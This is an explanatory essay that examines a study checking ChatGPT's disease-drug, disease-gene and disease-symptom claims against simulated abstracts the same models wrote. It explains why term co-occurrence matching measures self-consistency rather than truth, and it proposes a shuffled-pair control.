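# Testing a language model's claims against abstracts it wrote itself: what the result measures

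## Background: true claims, consistent claims and how they are checked

A large language model is a program that generates text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. A model's answers read fluently whether or not they are true, so researchers have devised many tests of how reliable its claims are. In one of these tests, the model first lists claims, for example that a certain drug treats a certain disease. The same model, or another from the same family, then writes imitation scientific abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers, and the researchers count how many of the claims appear in them. Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on ChatGPT in *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification*. Hamed and Rocha (2026) turned the procedure into instructions for other laboratories in *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation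 and verification*. What the count measures depends on how a model produces text and on what "reliable" means.

### Text by repeated random choice

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats. Many systems first limit the choice to the most likely tokens, so unlikely ones almost never appear.

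Suppose that after the words "The doctor prescribed" a model gives "amoxicillin" a probability of 0.6 and "doxycycline" 0.3. Six runs in ten will continue with amoxicillin and three in ten with doxycycline, and every later word depends on which drug was chosen. Each output is therefore one sample from the many that the same request could produce.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should in theory never vary, but in practice it does. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 responses gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and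 8 gave it as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add long lists of numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order changed with the number of other requests on the server. After the company replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the birthplace are true. Two outputs can differ in wording and still make the same claim, which matters when counting agreements.

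### Hallucination

Researchers call the fluent falsehoods that language models produce "hallucinations". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, but nothing in the answers indicated that they were guesses.

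Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, when a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that has not picked up a particular date from its training text cannot work it out. The paper compares generating text with the easier task of sorting ready-made statements into valid and invalid ones. Under its assumptions, a model's error rate in generating is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads to the estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even when the training text contains no errors.

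Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most of the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests are rewarding guessing.

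Hallucination has become less common but has not gone away. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports significantly less of it in OpenAI's recent model of that name. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

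### Accuracy, faithfulness and self-consistency

Definitions of hallucination often cover several faults. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, applies the word to content that is "unsupported, incorrect, or internally inconsistent". These faults are distinct, and a test can detect one while missing the others.

**Factual accuracy** is the share of a model's claims that are true of the world. For example, the cancer drug sotorasib acts on the mutant protein KRAS G12C. If a model is asked for the drug's target, "KRAS G12C" is a true claim and "KRAS G12D" is a false one. The drug's chemistry determines which answer is true, regardless of what any text says.

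**Faithfulness** is agreement with a supplied document. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on automated fact-checking, gives an example from an interview about airlines. Some airlines say that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, and one speaker agrees about the weather but not about labor. A machine-written summary states that experts disagree with the airlines, without separating the two issues. The summary is unfaithful because it misreports the speaker's view of the weather, whether or not the airlines are right about it. A perfectly faithful summary of a mistaken document repeats the mistake. The document can be as short as the request itself. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word has only one.

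**Self-consistency** is agreement among a model's outputs, whether or not they are true. The sotorasib question comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues describe a model that sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D when given identical instructions. To measure this variation, they group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

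Self-consistency can also be expressed as a number. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) defines it, for a given question, as the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer. If nine versions in ten produce answer A and the tenth produces answer B, two independent draws agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The paper's main analysis treats a question as stable at 0.8 or above, so this question counts as stable. With an eight-to-two split, the probability drops to 0.68 and the question counts as unstable. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a researcher can work out the score without knowing any medicine.

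The field's terms make these properties easy to confuse. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed the research since 2019 and found no agreed definition of consistency. They also point out that a model may be internally consistent and factually wrong. Work on automatic summaries often uses "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the source document. That property is faithfulness, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean truth.

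A medical exam question in Ganesh and colleagues shows how a model can be consistently wrong. The patient is 24 years old and 28 weeks pregnant, has had fever and joint pain for two days, and is being tested for Lyme disease. The researchers gave the question to two related models several times, changing only the order of the answer options. Llama3-8B gave different answers as the order changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct picked tetracycline every time, even though tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was available. An ordinary benchmark records one error for each model. The errors differ for a user, however, because someone who asks Llama3-8B-Instruct again to check its answer gets the same wrong drug.

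All four combinations of truth and self-consistency occur:

| | The model repeats the answer | The answer changes between runs or phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | Fado is the national music of Portugal. | Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C (other runs give G12D). |
| **False claim** | Tetracycline is the right choice for the pregnant patient. | Kalai was born on 3 July (other runs give 15 June or 1 January). |

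The fado answer is another example from Farquhar and colleagues, whose model gave it in every sample. How often each combination occurs varies with the subject and has to be measured, but the table is enough to show that neither repetition nor wavering settles whether a claim is true.

### What an automated check needs

Expert judgement is the obvious standard for checking whether claims are true, but it is slow. Full Fact annotated answers by hand for its first report, which covered 22 questions. Hamed and colleagues wanted to check thousands of associations, meaning claims that pair a disease with a drug, a gene or a symptom. They judged that searching the literature by hand would be accurate but infeasible at that scale. At five minutes a claim, one reader would need more than 400 hours to check 5,000 claims.

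Ordinary prose takes more checks because each sentence can contain several claims. *MiniCheck* cites a collection of machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

An automatic checker needs a claim, a reference text and a matching rule, which decides whether the text supports the claim. *MiniCheck* writes the rule as a function M(D, c) that returns 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it does not. A claim passes when the function returns 1 for at least one document. The rule can be strict or loose. *MiniCheck* trains a small language model to judge whether everything in the claim follows from the document. Hamed and colleagues use a rule that needs much less computation, under which an association passes when both of its terms occur in the same abstract (a match).

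Under either rule, the result describes how the claim relates to the document. A "1" means that the claim agrees with the document or, under the looser rule, only that its terms appear there. To conclude that the claim is true, one must also assume that the document is right about the matter. Researchers who want to test factual accuracy need an external reference, meaning a source of truth that the tested model did not write, such as a curated database or the judgement of experts.

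### PubMed, ontologies and retrieval

Researchers usually check biomedical claims against PubMed, a free database of the research literature run by the US National Library of Medicine. Most of its records for research articles include the abstract, which makes it convenient for automatic searching. Hamed and Rocha report that a search for "human diseases" returns more than seven million records, of which the website lets a user download 10,000 at a time. Published abstracts contain errors, but they report work that people did on patients, cells or data, which connects them to the world independently of the tested model. A claim missing from the downloaded records may still be true, so Hamed and colleagues label such a claim as yet to be verified.

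Searching for a disease by name is difficult because many diseases have several names. Biomedical ontologies help with this. They are controlled lists of terms in which every entry has an identifier, a preferred name, synonyms and links to broader terms. For example, the Human Disease Ontology gives hypertension the identifier DOID:10763, lists "HTN", "hyperpiesia" and "vascular hypertensive disorder" as exact synonyms, and places it under diseases of the arteries. There are similar ontologies for chemical substances including drugs (ChEBI), for symptoms (SYMP) and for the biological processes in which genes take part (the Gene Ontology).

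A program can look up each term of an association in the right ontology and accept it if it equals a preferred name or a synonym. This catches invented diseases and misspelled drugs, but not false pairings of real terms. For example, the program would accept hypertension as a disease and insulin as a drug whether or not insulin treats hypertension. Hamed and colleagues therefore use ontologies to check the terms and the literature to check the link between them.

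Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means finding documents relevant to a request and placing them in the model's input before it answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a medical version, in which a system composes its answers from a pre-approved set of sources and can decline to answer when those sources contain no evidence. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and gives it an outside text to follow, so the quality of the answer depends on finding the right text. When Ganesh and colleagues added a word-based search of Wikipedia to their models, the models gave stable, correct answers to more questions. But rewording a question could bring up a different document, which sometimes changed the answer.

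The same technique works on ontologies. Exact matching fails on a phrase like "rapid weight loss" when the ontology has only "weight loss". Hamed and Rocha therefore convert every symptom term into a list of numbers, so that terms with similar meanings are close together, and fetch the 30 nearest ontology terms for each phrase. A language model then chooses among these terms, but it did not write the list they come from.

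The test with simulated abstracts keeps the same claims and matching rule but replaces the reference text with abstracts written by a language model. These abstracts have the title and style of a PubMed record but report no real study. Hamed and Rocha describe them as a testbed for the consistency of ChatGPT's knowledge. The question is what a researcher learns from finding a model's claim in a reference text that the model also wrote.

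## The test with simulated abstracts and its results

Hamed and colleagues ran the test with simulated abstracts last, after checking ChatGPT's associations against ontologies and PubMed. The final score is a coverage rate, the share of associations with at least one match. The results come from the 2025 study, and Hamed and Rocha's protocol describes the steps in more detail.

### The list of associations

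The prompt for the associations is "one-shot", meaning it consists of an instruction and one worked example. In the symptom version, the instruction is to return ten disease-symptom pairs in JSON, a machine-readable text format. The example pairs epistaxis with nosebleed, which is the everyday name for the same condition, and gives each an ontology identifier.

Hamed and colleagues asked for 5,000 associations of each type. The lists they used contain 2,625 disease-drug, 5,008 disease-gene and 5,466 disease-symptom associations, a total of 13,099. Each record in the gene list links a disease to a gene and a biological process the gene takes part in. For example, one record links hypertension to the gene ACE and the regulation of blood pressure. Because the prompt asks for a fixed number of pairs, the model can't leave a place empty, which encourages guessing.

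Hamed and colleagues printed nine sample records in a preprint of the study. The three symptom records are plausible: headache for essential hypertension, frequent urination for diabetes, and shortness of breath for asthma. The three drug records pair breast cancer with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug; asthma with zidovudine, which treats HIV infection; and high cholesterol with fluoxetine, an antidepressant. Hamed and colleagues define a disease-drug association as a link between a disease and a drug used to treat or manage it, so all three are false. Three records are far too few to estimate an error rate for the whole list, but a test of accuracy ought to catch claims like these.

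The records also contain invented identifiers. The three sample symptoms are numbered 1001, 1002 and 1003, whereas real identifiers in the Symptom Ontology have seven digits, such as SYMP:0019142 for swollen lymph nodes. The example in the prompt also has a four-digit number, so the model may have copied the pattern. In the preprint, Hamed and colleagues call the identifiers "entirely imaginary". The invented identifiers do not affect the coverage rate, because the program searches the abstracts for names.

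When Hamed and colleagues looked up the names in the ontologies, counting synonyms where they could, they found 97% to 99% of the diseases, 91% of the drugs, 80% of the genes and 61% of the symptoms. Symptoms had the lowest rate mainly because ChatGPT often described them in everyday or wordy phrases.

### Writing the abstracts

The prompt for the abstracts has two parts. A general instruction gives the model the role of simulating PubMed-style biomedical abstracts. A second message specifies a list of records, each with a random identifier of up to five characters, a realistic title and a 250-word abstract. The abstracts should investigate associations of human diseases and include details about diseases, genes, proteins and drugs. The researcher repeats the request until there are enough records.

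This prompt does not include the list of associations or name a disease, so the model chooses the subject of each abstract. An abstract about asthma can match the asthma pairs on the list, but it is unlikely to match pairs for diseases unrelated to asthma.

Hamed and colleagues stress that the abstracts came from an "entirely independent process". The separation means that a match can't be explained by a model copying the pairs from the list. However, only the two requests were separate. The same company trained all the models involved, so a false claim about a drug that one of them learned in training could appear in both the list and the abstracts.

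The study used four of OpenAI's models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. According to the study, each wrote about 5,000 abstracts, although the protocol gives a lower figure. Hamed and Rocha estimate that generating and checking 1,000 abstracts takes two to six hours. Matching takes less than two minutes of that, so nearly all the time goes to generating text. Hamed and colleagues report that part of the planned generation exceeded their funding, and they recommend that future studies use open models to avoid the cost.

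### Counting the matches

For each association, the program searches a model's abstracts one at a time. When it finds an abstract that contains both terms, it adds one to its counter and moves on to the next association. If no abstract contains both terms, the association remains unmatched.

One example is the pair asthma and shortness of breath. The first abstract is about breast cancer, so the program moves on. The second mentions asthma and wheezing but not shortness of breath, so the program moves on again. The third contains both "asthma" and "shortness of breath", so the pair counts as matched and the program never reads the fourth. The result would be the same if another 200 abstracts also contained the pair.

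Stopping at the first match saves time but doesn't show how many abstracts contain the pair. In the PubMed check, Hamed and colleagues counted every abstract that contained a pair, and found more than 3,000 for diabetes mellitus and insulin. They also warn that an association found in only one abstract may, in most cases, be a coincidental match. The coverage rate for simulated abstracts gives such an association the same weight as one that the model mentions in many abstracts.

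The search also requires exact wording. One sample record gives the disease name as "Diabetes Mellitus Type 2", so an abstract that uses the more common "type 2 diabetes" would not match, even if it discussed insulin at length. Hamed and Rocha suggest converting texts to lower case, which would remove differences in capitalization but not in wording.

The last step is the division:

coverage rate = associations with at least one match ÷ all associations on the list

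GPT-4o's abstracts matched 375 of the 2,625 disease-drug associations, or 14.29%. The number of abstracts strongly affects this percentage but does not appear in the formula. The earlier checks did not filter the list, so the 2,625 include associations whose terms were missing from the ontologies and pairs that were never found in PubMed.

### The results for four models

Hamed and colleagues report these numbers of matched associations, with the coverage rate in brackets:

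| Model that wrote the abstracts | Disease-drug (of 2,625) | Disease-gene (of 5,008) | Disease-symptom (of 5,466) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 (0.38%) | 15 (0.30%) | 100 (1.83%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45 (1.71%) | 0 (0.00%) | 299 (5.47%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 201 (7.66%) | 186 (3.71%) | 788 (14.42%) |
| GPT-4o | 375 (14.29%) | 74 (1.48%) | 1,560 (28.54%) |

Across the three types, GPT-4's abstracts matched 125 of the 13,099 associations, or about 1%, and GPT-4o's matched 2,009, or about 15%. GPT-4o, also the model named in the published prompt for the associations, matched more than 37 times as many disease-drug pairs as GPT-4. The order of the models is not the same in every column, though. GPT-4o-mini matched two and a half times as many gene associations as GPT-4o, and GPT-4 Turbo matched none.

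Differences in wording between the list of gene associations and the abstracts, perhaps together with a narrow choice of subjects, are a likelier cause of that zero than a lack of knowledge. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation because the list includes textbook material, such as the link between type 2 diabetes and the insulin gene, and the prompt asked for genes. A model with a coverage rate of zero might still answer many of the same questions correctly if someone asked it directly.

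Most associations had no match in any model's abstracts. The four models together matched at most 631 disease-drug associations, the total if no two models matched the same one. At least 1,994, or 76% of the list, therefore had no match. The unmatched share was at least 94% for genes and at least 49% for symptoms.

The rates are much higher when real abstracts serve as the reference. Among PubMed abstracts from 2020 to 2024, coverage was 90% for drugs, 89% for genes and 62% for symptoms. Hamed and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the size of their PubMed collections, which held between 250,000 and 650,000 abstracts. Size is a reasonable explanation for low rates in general, but it does not by itself show why symptom associations did worst against PubMed and best against the abstracts of all four models.

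The authors take the symptom result as a sign that ChatGPT models have the potential to identify consistent links between diseases and symptoms. Vocabulary may explain part of this result. Hamed and Rocha attribute the low PubMed rate for symptoms to researchers' use of scientific terms, whereas ChatGPT tends towards everyday language. If the list and a simulated abstract both contain "shortness of breath", they match. A published abstract with the medical term "dyspnea" does not match, although it describes the same symptom. A model's terms can therefore match its own abstracts more often than published ones, whether or not its claims are true.

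### What the authors conclude

Hamed and colleagues write that the coverage proved that ChatGPT's ability to generate associations had some basis and was "not random". They concede that the overlap was low, but consider it "a good test of trust".

In the protocol, Hamed and Rocha tell users to expect newer models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) to be more comprehensive and provide better coverage than GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They present the percentages from 2025 as reasonable expectations for anyone who repeats the test. They also recommend looking for associations that appear in at least one abstract from each of several models, which they suggest are reproducible and "likely grounded in the model's training knowledge".

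Hamed and Rocha write that users should not interpret low percentages as a failure of the model, because a small number of abstracts gives each association few chances to appear. Hamed and colleagues leave open whether an association missing from PubMed is true, and there is even more reason for such caution with simulated abstracts, since there are far fewer of them. Even for the symptom associations, which had the highest rates, they say that further investigation must establish whether the matched claims are correct.

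Hamed and Rocha add that finding two terms together does not show that one causes the other, and that their method may overestimate weak associations. They tuned the protocol for the ChatGPT models in the study, so other models may behave differently.

Given these caveats, the result supports much less than the phrase "a good test of trust" suggests. Even the more modest of the two conclusions, "not random", needs a comparison. Medical abstracts mention many diseases, drugs and symptoms, so some pairs will occur together by accident. If a researcher shuffled the list so that each disease had a randomly chosen drug, and the coverage rate fell from 14% to 1%, that would be good evidence that the original pairs were not arbitrary. A fall to 12% would be very weak evidence. The study reports no such shuffled-pair control, so the share of matches that are accidental is unknown.

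Trust requires more, because a model can produce associations that are far from random and still wrong. It is also unclear what result would have lowered the authors' trust. They count a match in ChatGPT's favor but do not count a missing match against it, which is understandable because a few thousand abstracts cannot mention every true association. But if a model invented half of its list and never repeated the inventions in its abstracts, its coverage rate would be low, and the authors could use the same reasoning to attribute that to the small number of abstracts. If the model did repeat its inventions, its rate would go up.

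The advice to look for associations that several models share sets a stricter standard, but few associations in the 2025 data can meet it. If two or more models matched a disease-drug pair, at least one of them was not GPT-4o. The other three models matched 10, 45 and 201 pairs, so at most 256 pairs, just under 10% of the list, can qualify. The same calculation gives at most 89 gene associations (under 2% of the list) and 1,187 symptom associations (22%). The true numbers may be much lower. The models also all come from one company. Hamed and Rocha's wording partly acknowledges this limitation, since a claim can be grounded in what a model learned in training and still be false because the training text was false.

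### From tested text to reference text

Simulated abstracts first had a different role, in a study meant to check what ChatGPT wrote against the published literature (Hamed, Lee and colleagues, *Challenging the Machinery of Generative AI with Fact-Checking*, 2023; conference version 2024). The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier ChatGPT model, write 1,000 imitation articles about human diseases and genes. Their prompt is close to the later one, with the same three fields and the same random identifier of up to five characters.

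They then turned the texts into networks. Each point in a network is a disease or gene, and the program linked two points when both terms occurred in the same text. Long ontology terms rarely appear in full, so the program also accepted pairs of neighboring words from them, such as "breast cancer" for "female breast cancer". The researchers built one large network, with 9,997 points and 121,589 links, from about 200,000 PubMed abstracts. They also built ten small networks from random samples of 250 ChatGPT articles, with between 108 and 141 links each.

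The program searched the PubMed network for every link in each small network and found 70% to 86% of them, depending on the sample. The ten samples were drawn from the same 1,000 articles, so many articles were in more than one sample. The range therefore understates how much the result might vary with newly written articles. In the sample with the lowest overlap, the researchers also checked the links between genes by hand and judged them valid. One of these links joins PSEN1 and PSEN2, genes whose mutations can cause early-onset Alzheimer's disease.

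The study may help explain the low coverage rates of 2025. Hamed and colleagues found that, on average, 250 ChatGPT articles mentioned 60 different diseases, while 250 PubMed abstracts mentioned 93. If later models also keep returning to the same subjects, their abstracts will miss many of the diseases on a list of several thousand associations. This is only a possibility, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is older than the four models in the later test and the prompts differ somewhat.

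The 2023 study tested ChatGPT's text against the published literature, while the 2025 test checks ChatGPT's list of associations against text that ChatGPT wrote. The program works in much the same way in both, looking for pairs of terms from one collection in another, and both studies report the result as a percentage. But an error has opposite effects on the two percentages.

Suppose a model tends to link a gene with a disease in which the gene plays no part. In 2023, this link would have appeared in an imitation article, and the program would have looked for it in PubMed. Unless real researchers had mentioned the two terms together for some other reason, the program would not have found the link, and the overlap would have gone down. More such mistakes would have lowered the model's score further.

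In the 2025 test, when the model's list contains a false link, the program looks for that link in the simulated abstracts. The tendency that led the model to list the link can also lead it to repeat the link in an abstract, which counts as a match and raises the coverage rate. A model that repeats its mistakes in the abstracts therefore scores higher than one that lists the same mistakes but leaves them out of the abstracts. Correct but unusual associations tend to score badly, because a model asked for generic abstracts about human disease is unlikely to mention them.

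The stated purpose of the test also changed between versions. In the preprint, Hamed and colleagues said it was to assess whether a model can write simulated abstracts that contain valid associations. This treats the list of associations as the standard and tests the abstracts against it. In the published version, they said the purpose was to assess ChatGPT's consistency. The change is an improvement because the list could not have served as a standard of validity. ChatGPT wrote it, and it includes pairs like asthma and zidovudine. When a list and a set of abstracts both come from ChatGPT models, a mismatch between them doesn't show which is wrong.

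The PubMed abstracts could have helped with this, since they come from outside the model. For example, a researcher could calculate what share of the 375 disease-drug associations in GPT-4o's abstracts also occur in PubMed, and compare it with the share for the 2,250 associations absent from GPT-4o's abstracts. If the first share were higher, a match in simulated abstracts would at least help to predict a match in the literature. The study reports the two sets of coverage rates separately, so this comparison can't be made from them.

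## What a match between a claim and an abstract shows

Hamed and colleagues applied the same matching rule to simulated abstracts and to real ones from PubMed, so a fault in the rule affects both results. The rule requires only that both terms appear in the same abstract, so it accepts many pairs that lack the claimed relation and misses others that have it.

### Pairs that match without the claimed relation

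The prescribing information for a drug is a good text for trying out the rule, because it mentions many diseases for different reasons. Novartis' *Tegretol* is the prescribing information for carbamazepine, the epilepsy drug that ChatGPT paired with breast cancer. It is much longer than an abstract, but the rule works on it in the same way. If the program ignores capital letters, all four of these pairs match:

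| Term paired with carbamazepine | What the prescribing information reports | Does the drug treat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve pain in the face | Trials showed that the drug works | Yes |
| Absence seizures, a type of epileptic seizure | The drug does not appear to control them | No |
| Aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells | Patients on the drug have five to eight times the usual risk | No, it can cause it |
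| Hepatic porphyria, a disorder of the liver | Doctors should avoid the drug, because patients have had acute attacks while taking it | No, it may make it worse |

A disease-drug association means that the drug treats or manages the disease, so only the first pair is a true association. A program that looks only for names can't distinguish that pair from a failed treatment, a side effect or a warning.

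Lists cause another kind of error. *From HDAC to Voltage-Gated Ion Channels* (Pellegrino, Ricci and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on epilepsy drugs as possible cancer treatments. One sentence of its abstract names five drugs, followed by "breast, prostate, brain and other cancers". A program able to interpret that sentence would pair each drug with each of the three named cancers, making 15 pairs. One would be gabapentin and breast cancer, although the review's chapter on breast cancer has no section on gabapentin.

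Two terms can also occur in the same abstract for unrelated reasons. A study of people with HIV might mention zidovudine as their treatment and asthma as another illness some of them have. The pair would match even though nobody in the study took zidovudine for asthma.

The prompt for the simulated abstracts makes such accidents more likely because it instructs the model to include diseases, genes, proteins and drugs in a 250-word abstract. An abstract that names three diseases and four drugs contains 12 disease-drug pairs. If all 12 are on the list of associations, all 12 count as matches, even if the abstract describes only one treatment.

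Short gene symbols can also produce false matches. The sample records include the genes ACE and INS. Hamed and Rocha advise users to convert texts to lower case, but their published steps do not specify that a term must match a whole word. A program that accepts parts of words would find "ace" in "placebo" and "ins" in "proteins", so it would report the ACE gene in any drug trial abstract that mentions a placebo.

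The same problem could affect one of the study's own examples. Hamed and colleagues found about 9,000 co-occurrences of breast cancer and the gene ATM, which they take as a sign that the gene may cause the disease. Inherited ATM mutations do raise the risk of breast cancer, but "atm" also occurs inside "treatment", so a search that accepts parts of words would count a large share of all abstracts on treating breast cancer. GPT-4 Turbo's simulated abstracts are some evidence against this error, because they matched no gene associations at all, which would be very surprising if the program accepted parts of words. Anyone who repeats the test should still check that the program matches only whole words.

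### Relations that an exact search misses

ChatGPT sometimes wrote "sad mood" where the Symptom Ontology has "depression". Researchers rarely use "sad mood" in abstracts, so a search for it will miss most of the literature on depression as a symptom. The program uses synonyms when it looks up single terms in the ontologies, but according to the published steps, it searches for associations using only the names on the list.

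Searching for synonyms as well would recover some of the missing matches, but it would also add false ones. Hamed and colleagues give "facial redness" and "inflammation" as an example of everyday and formal wording, but most inflammation has nothing to do with the face. Another of their examples is "seizures" and "febrile convulsion", which is only a seizure that comes with a fever. Even a good synonym can have a second meaning. A program that replaced "sad mood" with "depression" would find a false match in the prescribing information for carbamazepine, where Novartis warns against giving the drug to patients with a history of "bone marrow depression". That term means that the marrow makes too few blood cells.

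Unusual disease names have a similar effect. ChatGPT paired the blood-pressure drug losartan with hypertensive heart disease (heart disease caused by high blood pressure). Hamed and colleagues found very few abstracts with both terms, although they cite two papers supporting losartan for hypertension and heart disease. An abstract on losartan for "hypertension" doesn't match, because the program searches for the longer name. The low count is therefore due more to the choice of name than to a lack of evidence.

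### The check against PubMed

Hamed and colleagues searched PubMed abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and counted 2,375 of the 2,625 disease-drug associations on the list (90.48%) as "verified". The rates for earlier periods were slightly lower. A reader could easily take the result to mean that about nine in ten of ChatGPT's claims about drugs are true.

The authors explain "verified" more modestly. They start from the premise that an association is verified if it occurs frequently in PubMed abstracts, and they add that their research "does not further explore the semantics of such associations". The program uses a looser standard and accepts any association that occurs at least once. Associations had 107 matching abstracts on average, but a few very common pairs, such as diabetes and insulin, can raise an average a lot.

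The result is also consistent with many false claims. Only 250 associations failed the check. Suppose a third of the list, or 875 associations, were false. Even if all 250 failures were false claims, the program would still have counted 625 false claims as verified. The 90% figure does not rule this out, because the study did not measure how often false claims match.

Hamed and colleagues' preprint gives three sample disease-drug pairs: breast cancer with carbamazepine, asthma with zidovudine, and high cholesterol with fluoxetine. These suggest that the question matters, because none of the drugs is approved for the disease ChatGPT paired it with. Novartis, for example, lists carbamazepine's uses as epilepsy and trigeminal neuralgia. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but none of these pairings is an established treatment. The study does not report whether the three pairs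 were among the 2,375 that passed.

A match for carbamazepine and breast cancer is almost certain somewhere in PubMed, because researchers have tested the drug on breast cancer cells in the laboratory. An early example is *Enhancement of HER-2 degradation by carbamazepine in breast cancer SKBR-3 cell line* (2006). The cells in that study make large amounts of HER2, a protein that drives the growth of some breast tumors, and carbamazepine reduced the amount.

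Meng, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Carbamazepine promotes Her-2 protein degradation in breast cancer cells*, studied how this happens. HER2 depends on a second protein, Hsp90, to keep it stable. Carbamazepine blocks an enzyme that normally removes small chemical tags from Hsp90. With the tags in place, Hsp90 no longer stabilizes HER2, and the cell breaks it down. Pellegrino and colleagues also describe an experiment with clumps of breast cancer cells on a layer of cells from the lining of lymph vessels. The clumps normally open gaps in the layer, much as a tumor does when it spreads, and carbamazepine reduced the gaps.

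These findings come from cells in a dish. In *Voltage-gated sodium channel as a target for metastatic risk reduction*, Koltai, Mutoh and Waxman (2015) reviewed carbamazepine and similar drugs and concluded that many deserve clinical trials as additions to cancer treatment. That recommendation would make little sense if carbamazepine were already a treatment for breast cancer. The title of Meng and colleagues' paper still contains both terms, so a program that reads titles along with abstracts would count the claim as verified.

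The program would also miss relevant papers on the same pair. The review by Pellegrino and colleagues falls within the 2020–2024 period and has a section on carbamazepine in breast cancer, but its abstract lists "breast, prostate, brain and other cancers" and never uses the exact phrase "breast cancer". The English abstract of the 2006 study misspells the drug as "cabamazepine". A match for this pair therefore depends on phrasing and spelling, not on whether the drug helps patients.

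Hamed and colleagues looked more closely at a few associations with very little coverage. One was between the cancer drug lapatinib and non-small cell lung cancer, which they describe as "proven correct". They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration approved lapatinib, together with another drug, for breast cancer. That approval is good evidence for a link with breast cancer, but it doesn't support the claim about lung cancer. Following up weak matches by hand is sensible, provided the reader checks the exact disease and relation in the claim.

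### Matches by chance

Some pairs of terms will occur together by chance. The number of these chance matches depends on how common the two terms are and how many abstracts the program searches.

Suppose that a disease occurs in 0.2% of abstracts and a symptom in 1%, and that the presence of one has no effect on the presence of the other. The probability that a given abstract contains both is then 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. For N abstracts:

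expected chance matches = N × 0.00002

probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.00002)^N

With 5,000 abstracts, about as many as each model wrote for the study, the expected number of matches is 0.1 and the probability of at least one is 9.5%. With 250,000 abstracts, the size of the smallest PubMed collection, the expected number is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. An unrelated pair with these frequencies would therefore almost certainly count as verified against PubMed.

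Rarer terms are less likely to match by accident, but they still can. If asthma occurred in 1% of abstracts and zidovudine in only 0.02%, a collection of 250,000 abstracts would have a 39% chance of containing the pair by accident. For the largest collection, which has 650,000 abstracts, the chance would be 73%.

The frequencies in these examples are invented, and the real ones vary from term to term. If every symptom association had a 9.5% chance of matching by accident, about 520 of the 5,466 would do so. GPT-4's abstracts matched only 100, so most of the listed terms are probably rarer in its abstracts than in the first example.

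Some subjects can come up much more often, though. If a model mentions diabetes in 5% of its abstracts and fatigue in 10%, about 25 of 5,000 abstracts should mention both by chance. Fatigue is a real symptom of diabetes, but the expected number would be the same for any other symptom mentioned as often. A claim that links two common terms can therefore have a match even if the terms are unrelated. A true claim about a rare disease and its only drug may have none.

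The PubMed collections also differ from a random sample of the literature. Hamed and colleagues built a separate collection for each type of association by searching for diseases and drugs, diseases and genes, or diseases and symptoms. This is a reasonable way to find relevant abstracts, but it makes those terms more common in the collection than in PubMed as a whole, so accidental matches are more likely.

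### The shuffled-pair control

A researcher does not need to know the frequency of every term to estimate how many matches are accidental. The shuffled-pair control measures this directly:

1. Take the list of associations and separate the diseases from the drugs.
2. Pair each disease with a drug drawn at random from the same list, so that every term is used as often as before.
3. Remove any new pair that was on the original list.
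4. Run the same matching program on the same abstracts and record the coverage rate.
5. Repeat with many different shuffles.

The shuffled lists contain the same common and rare terms as the original, and the abstracts do not change, so only the pairing differs. If the original list matches more often than the shuffled ones, the difference must come from how ChatGPT paired the terms.

GPT-4o's abstracts matched 375 disease-drug associations. If 99 shuffled lists averaged 330 matches, with results between 280 and 390, the original list would be within the normal range for random pairs, and its 375 matches would be no evidence of a link. If the shuffled lists instead averaged 40 matches and none had more than 60, the original would stand out, because a random list would have the most matches of the 100 lists only about once in a hundred times.

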